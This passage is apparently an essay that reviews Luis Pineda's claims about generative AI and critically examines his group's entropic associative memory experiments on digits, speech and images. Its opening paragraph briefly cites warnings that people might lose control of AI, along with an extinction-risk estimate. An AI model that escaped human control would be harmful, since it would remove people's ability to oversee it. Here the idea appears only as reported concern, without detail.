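Oliva (2026) reports in *Más allá del algoritmo* that debates in CITA, the series of meetings that opened with Pineda's 2023 talk, have since produced warnings that mass adoption of AI serves corporate interests ahead of the common good. She links these warnings to calls from researchers abroad to regulate or slow AI development because people might lose control of it. Oliva cites Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and puts the danger above 10%. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026), this is Hubinger's personal estimate of the risk of human extinction within a decade, and he considers current models low-risk. The estimate is a judgement by someone who works on these systems,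 and it doesn't depend on their being conscious.

### Work, education and everyday use

Pineda's other forecasts have been more accurate. He told his audience in 2023 that generative AI would last and that people would use it more and more. In the UNAM Global interview, he said society would inevitably adopt it if it proved useful. According to a Gaceta UNAM headline, probably from 2023, ChatGPT had more than 200 million users. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026).

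He also expected AI to replace jobs, creating a need for better-qualified professionals and for new ways of thinking about and evaluating education. The Remote Labor Index makes job replacement more plausible than it was in 2023, although the index measures what agents can do, not how many people have lost work to them. Its projects are professional work, so better qualifications may protect people less than Pineda expected.

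Pineda advises users to check ChatGPT's answers against other sources, and the research on consistency suggests two additions. Users can ask an important factual question again in a new conversation. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence because a model can repeat the same error. When a conversation has gone off course, Laban and colleagues' results suggest starting again with all the details in one message instead of adding another correction.

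Pineda's advice assumes that users can judge the answers they get. He appears to know this, because in November 2026 he called for people with academic training, a critical outlook and, as Sociedad Noticias puts it, enough knowledge to evaluate the results. His advice works for a school essay or a summary of Sor Juana's life, but much less well for a new algorithm for 3-SAT, which very few people could evaluate without help and for which another program did part of the checking.

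This casts doubt on Pineda's 2023 claim that a more educated and critical society is the *only* long-term solution. At the same event, Alejandro Pisanty of UNAM's Faculty of Chemistry suggested extending existing rules to AI one application at a time, starting with specific problems in areas such as medical devices or political propaganda. Regulators already require pacemakers to be tested before patients receive them, so patients don't have to rely on their own education to judge whether the devices are safe.

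## Experiments with the entropic associative memory

Pineda's experiments are easier to check than his arguments about interpretation because he and his colleagues have published code and results for a working system. Their entropic associative memory stores pictures and speech sounds and retrieves them from cues. They designed it to have properties they believe neural networks lack, such as immediately rejecting a cue that matches nothing in memory.

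### How the table works

An ordinary computer memory works by address, so a program has to know where an item is before it can fetch it. An associative memory works by content, as when a few notes bring back a whole song. Pineda, Fuentes and Morales (2021), in *An entropic associative memory*, build one from a plain table. Each column is a feature, each row is a value the feature can take, and an item has one value per column. There are three operations:

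- To register an item, the program marks the item's cell in every column. Earlier marks stay.
- To recognise a cue, it checks that all the cue's cells carry marks. A single unmarked cell is enough to reject the cue.
- To retrieve an item, it makes the same check and then picks a marked value in each column at random, favouring values close to the cue's.

Suppose there are three features with three possible values each, and the program registers (1,2,3), (1,3,3) and (2,2,1). The table then looks like this:

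| Value | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | marked | | marked |
| 2 | marked | marked | |
| 3 | | marked | marked |

The memory rejects (3,2,3) because no stored item had the value 3 for the first feature. It accepts (2,3,3), which was never stored, because each of its values came from some stored item. With two marked cells in each of three columns, the memory accepts 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 items, five of which are new.

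Pineda and his co-authors measure this looseness by the table's entropy:

e = −(1/n) Σ log₂ νᵢ, with νᵢ = 1/μᵢ

Here n is the number of columns and μᵢ is the number of marked cells in column i. The minus sign and the fraction cancel, so the entropy e is the average of log₂ μᵢ over the columns, with an empty column counting as zero. In the example every column contributes log₂ 2 = 1, so the entropy is 1 bit. If no column is empty, the table admits 2^(en) items, which is again 8 in the example.

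Whether the memory should accept (2,3,3) depends on what the features represent. If the stored items are three people's handwritten sevens, (2,3,3) may be another valid seven, in which case the memory has generalised. If the columns hold facts, it may be a false memory. For example, if a table with one column for people and one for birthplaces stores Sor Juana with Nepantla and Turing with London, it also accepts Sor Juana with London, because it records which values have occurred but not which ones occurred together.

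A table can also be too empty or too full. With only (1,2,3) in it, the entropy is 0 and the memory accepts only an exact copy. Adding (3,1,2) to the three items in the example marks the last empty cells, so the memory accepts all 27 possible items and is useless. Pineda calls this the entropy trade-off, and in the experiments it appears between precision (the share of accepted cues that belong) and recall (the share of belonging cues that are accepted). Low entropy usually gives high precision and poor recall, and very high entropy does the reverse.

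The group counts all 2^(en) items as stored, which makes the memory's capacity look enormous. Morales, Hernández and colleagues (2022), in *Entropic Associative Memory for Manuscript Symbols*, registered an average of 772 items in tables of 64 columns and 64 rows. The entropy was 4.5, so each table admitted about 10⁸⁷ items. This is only about one in 10²⁹ of the possible combinations, which is why the memory can still reject items despite admitting so many. But calling all the admitted items "stored" is generous, because such a table has 4,096 on-off cells, enough for exact copies of only ten items. By the group's measure, a completely full table would also have the largest capacity.

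### Digits, letters and rejection

The memory uses short lists of feature values, so in all the experiments below, a deep network called an encoder first turns each picture or sound into a list of numbers. The program then rounds each number to one of the rows. A second network, the decoder, turns retrieved values back into a picture or sound. The group used separate examples to train the networks, fill the tables and test the result.

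| Published | Items | Number of tables | Columns × rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Handwritten digits | 10 | 64 × 32 |
| 2022 | Handwritten letters and digits | 36 | 64 × 64 |
| 2022 | Mexican Spanish speech sounds | 22 | 32 × 8 |
| 2023 | Clothes, shoes and bags | 1 | 256 × 4 |
| 2024 | Animals and vehicles | 1 | 1,024 × 16 |

The group chose the table sizes by trial, keeping those that worked well. With a single row, each digit's table accepted every image, so recall was 100% and precision was 10%, the share of test images that showed that digit. Precision became satisfactory from 32 rows upwards, but tables with very many rows began to miss digits they should have accepted. The group also put two digits in each table, which raised the entropy but still worked. Five months after publication, Pineda, Fuentes and Morales (2021) reported in *Author Correction* that a programming bug had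 made the results of these two experiments wrong. They replaced the graphs and toned down the text, which now describes recall as "high" instead of "very high". The overall conclusion did not change.

Some test digits were so badly written that the memory rejected them no matter how full it was. When the researchers bypassed the memory and connected the encoder directly to the decoder, the networks still produced a digit, which could be the wrong one. The researchers also tested digits with the top half covered. The memory rejected many of these cues, so they relaxed the check to let up to three of the 64 features fail. This retrieved more digits but also produced more mistakes. For instance, one covered 2 was retrieved as a 2, a 6 and perhaps a 4.

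This is an advantage for some uses because a system that can detect unfamiliar input is less likely to make up an answer. One of Pineda's complaints about ChatGPT was that it made up answers. But the birthplace example shows that the table still accepts a false combination of familiar values.

For letters, the memory as a whole reached a precision of 0.887 and a recall of 0.836. Morales and colleagues compared it with a dense associative memory, a neural design by Dmitry Krotov and John Hopfield, which reached a precision of 0.781 on test images. The comparison is probably uneven, because Krotov and Hopfield designed their method to learn from pixels, whereas the entropic memory received features from a network already trained on labelled letters. That network's own classifier had an accuracy of 0.9 without any memory. Morales and colleagues sensibly conclude that an associative memory is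 not the best tool for classification.

### Speech sounds

Pineda and Morales (2022), in *Weighted entropic associative memory and phonetic learning*, replaced the on-off marks with counts. Each registration adds one to the item's cells, so the table records how common each value is, and retrieval favours common values. The entropy of a column is now calculated with Shannon's formula, which Pineda also uses in his theory of decisions. Thresholds let the memory reject cues that fall on rarely used cells.

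The researchers filled the tables with sounds from DIMEx100, the speech collection that Pineda's group had built years earlier. With the best settings, precision was almost 0.9 and recall 0.81. They also counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct each transcription. By that count, the memory improved on the network alone in all six settings they tried.

Their printed example is the sentence "Este es el resultado de ese trabajo" ("This is the result of that work"), which has 27 sounds. The network produced 225 symbols, because it labels many overlapping slices of the recording, and correcting them took 199 edits. The memory produced 178 symbols and needed 153 edits. Its output was 47 symbols shorter and needed 46 fewer edits, so nearly all the gain in this sentence could come from dropping symbols. Pineda and Morales themselves attribute the gain mainly to rejection.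 A better test would have compared the memory with a network that drops its least confident guesses.

Pineda and Morales also used the memory to collect new training material from radio and television. Over five rounds, the system picked out sounds it recognised, labelled them and retrained its networks on them. The classifier's accuracy fell slightly at first and then rose, to 0.83 in the best case. But recognition of the 2,000 sentences set aside from DIMEx100 did not improve. They suggest that the first version already fitted those sentences best. Rivera, Castellanos and Morales (2025), in *On the multi-objective hyperparameter optimization of the weighted entropic associative memory*, later tuned the settings automatically for digits, characters and speech, and found the largest gains in speech.

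### One table for everything

The later picture experiments dropped the separate tables. In *Imagery in the entropic associative memory* (2023), Pineda and Morales registered 14,000 small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags in a single 2-kilobyte table. They cued it with new pictures and had a classifier label what the memory returned. The label matched the cue's true class 85.7% of the time, against 88.2% for the classifier without the memory. In *Entropic associative memory for real world images* (2024), Hernández, Morales and Pineda repeated the design with 12,000 colour photographs, and the labels were correct 66.97% of the time. Their classifier alone scored 72.27% with half as many features.

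These percentages measure remembering less than they seem to. The setting σ controls how far a retrieved value may differ from the cue's. Hernández and colleagues set it so low that, as they note, the memory most likely returned the exact cue after rounding. In the clothes experiment σ was also equivalent to 0.4 of a row, so the memory probably did the same there. Much of the score therefore measures whether the memory accepts a good cue and whether the classifier can label it.

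Hernández and colleagues calculate that the memory holds 36 megabytes of photographs in 32 kilobytes, a ratio of 1,125 to 1. But the calculation leaves out the encoder and decoder, and retrieving the 12,000 photographs from the table requires cues that already resemble them.

Neither accuracy test measured whether the memory rejects foreign objects, because every test picture belonged to one of the classes in the memory. The memory did reject some cues after the researchers added heavy noise to them. Showing the clothes memory photographs of cats would have more directly tested rejection, the property the group values most.

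When the researchers raised σ, the retrieved pictures drifted away from the cue. A picture of trousers, for example, retrieved one that the classifier labelled a sandal. The researchers also made chains by using each retrieved picture as the next cue. One chain went from a car to a truck and then stayed with trucks. They call a clear picture of the right class a memory, a clear picture of another class an association, and a blurred but interpretable picture a product of imagination. The rest is noise, which the classifier often labelled "frog". These categories depend partly on how a person sees a blurred picture, and adding randomness to a list of features would produce some such pictures anyway. The experiments show that the system can produce variations, but they are weak evidence that it imagines anything.

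Morales and colleagues suggest that imagination, creativity and free will arise partly from the random element of associative memory. This is hard to reconcile with Pineda's argument that random numbers do not free a computer from determinism. The group ran its experiments as simulations on ordinary computers, so his argument also applies to the random choices in those simulations. The entropy formula measures how many options the table leaves open, and a machine that Pineda would call fully determined can compute it.

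### A memory with two readings

Pineda and Morales call the memory declarative because simple operations write, check and read its content directly, with no search and no training of the memory itself. They call it distributed because items share cells. In the small example, the mark for value 1 in the first column belongs to both (1,2,3) and (1,3,3), and the table alone doesn't show which items were registered.

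The memory can therefore be read as both symbolic and sub-symbolic. A single item is a set of features with definite values, as in symbolic AI. Once items overlap in the table, they lose their separate identities, much as a neural network's knowledge is spread over its weights. The group called the overlapped table sub-symbolic in 2021, and Pineda and Morales called it "symbolic but also distributed" in 2023, but both descriptions fit.

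However, the word "symbolic" overstates what the experiments achieve. The operations are transparent, but the features they operate on are about as opaque as the inside of any other network. The encoder produces these features, and they need not correspond to anything with a name, so a person can't read value 5 of feature 37 the way they can read the rule "penguins do not fly" in a robot's knowledge base.

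The table also lacks the structure to distinguish "cats chase dogs" from other arrangements of the same words. It could have columns for subject, verb and object, but after storing "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase mice" it would also accept "cats chase mice". Morales and Pineda (2025), in *The missing cue problem in hetero associative memory retrieval*, partly address this with a four-dimensional table that links pairs of objects, so that a digit can retrieve its associated letter and vice versa. The cue then selects a whole plane of possible letters but provides no way to choose among them. One of their three proposed solutions is "search and test", although the group's earlier papers had counted the absence of search as an advantage over neural memories.

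### How much the deep network does

The group plays down the role of the encoder and decoder. Pineda, Fuentes and Morales call the use of deep networks "a contingency", since another method could in principle supply the features. Pineda and Morales describe the networks as scaffolding around the memory. Morales and colleagues acknowledge more openly that the system's performance of course depends on them.

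The memory's performance seems to depend partly on the neural networks used with it. For the preprint of *An Entropic Associative Memory*, Pineda, Fuentes and Morales (2020) trained the classifier and the decoder separately, and the retrieved digits resembled their cues only when the entropy was around 2 or lower. For the published version they kept the same table and three operations but trained the networks together, and most retrieved digits stayed recognisable until the entropy reached about 3. In the clothes experiment, the memory did better with more features, roughly in step with the classifier, whose accuracy rose from 70.2% with 32 features to 88.2% with 256.

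This is to be expected from how the table works. Because the table does not record which values occurred together, it can represent sevens well only if almost any mixture of the features of sevens is still a seven. The encoder has to arrange the features so that this holds. *Exponential Capacity in Multilayer Hetero-Associative Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar result for a different family of memories, where the ability to generalise came from the encoder and not from the storage rule.

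The experiments therefore make a better case for adding a memory to deep learning than for replacing it. The table can store a new item in one step without retraining the network, and it can reject an unfamiliar cue. Neural networks can have both abilities too. Hernández and colleagues acknowledge that neural memories can reject a cue with a preset threshold, and the weighted entropic memory also has thresholds. To show that the deep network is a contingency, the group would need similar results with features from another source, and none of these five studies tries that.

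### Attention as an associative memory

The contrast between associative memories and neural networks is weaker still for language models. Ramsauer and colleagues (2021), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, studied a modern form of the Hopfield network, a neural associative memory that Hopfield introduced in 1982. It stores patterns x₁, x₂ and so on as lists of numbers. Given a cue q, one retrieval step produces

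new q = Σ wᵢ xᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(β xᵢ·q) / Σⱼ exp(β xⱼ·q)

The product xᵢ·q measures how well pattern i matches the cue, and β sets how strongly the best match dominates. If multiplying by β gives three stored patterns scores of 4, 1 and 0, the first receives about 94% of the weight, so the result is close to that pattern. If the scores are nearly equal, the result is a blend of the patterns.

Ramsauer and colleagues showed that attention performs this calculation in a transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT. Each word in the text supplies a "key", which acts as a stored pattern, and the word the model is processing supplies a "query", which acts as the cue. Attention computes the same weights and uses them to mix information from the matching words. The retrieval heads that Yang and colleagues found in Llama are an example of this lookup. In *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks*, Santos,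 Niculae and colleagues (2025) mention the link with attention as one reason for the renewed interest in associative memories. In their first paper, Pineda and his co-authors cite Ramsauer and colleagues, but only for a practical improvement on Hopfield's model.

A language model therefore looks things up by content many times for every word it produces. These lookups return mixtures, so the group's description of neural memories as "photographic" doesn't fit the model well. Unlike the entropic memory, which overlaps its items, attention keeps a separate entry for each word, and it covers only the text in front of the model. Attention weights always add up to 1, so an attention step returns something even when nothing matches well, and other parts of the model would have to learn to ignore the result.

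Pineda's design may help on this last point, but the published experiments don't show whether it does. None of the five studies compares the memory with a language model or stores any text. A simple comparison would put the same list of items in a model's prompt and in the memory's table, and count how often each wrongly recognises an item that was not on the list.
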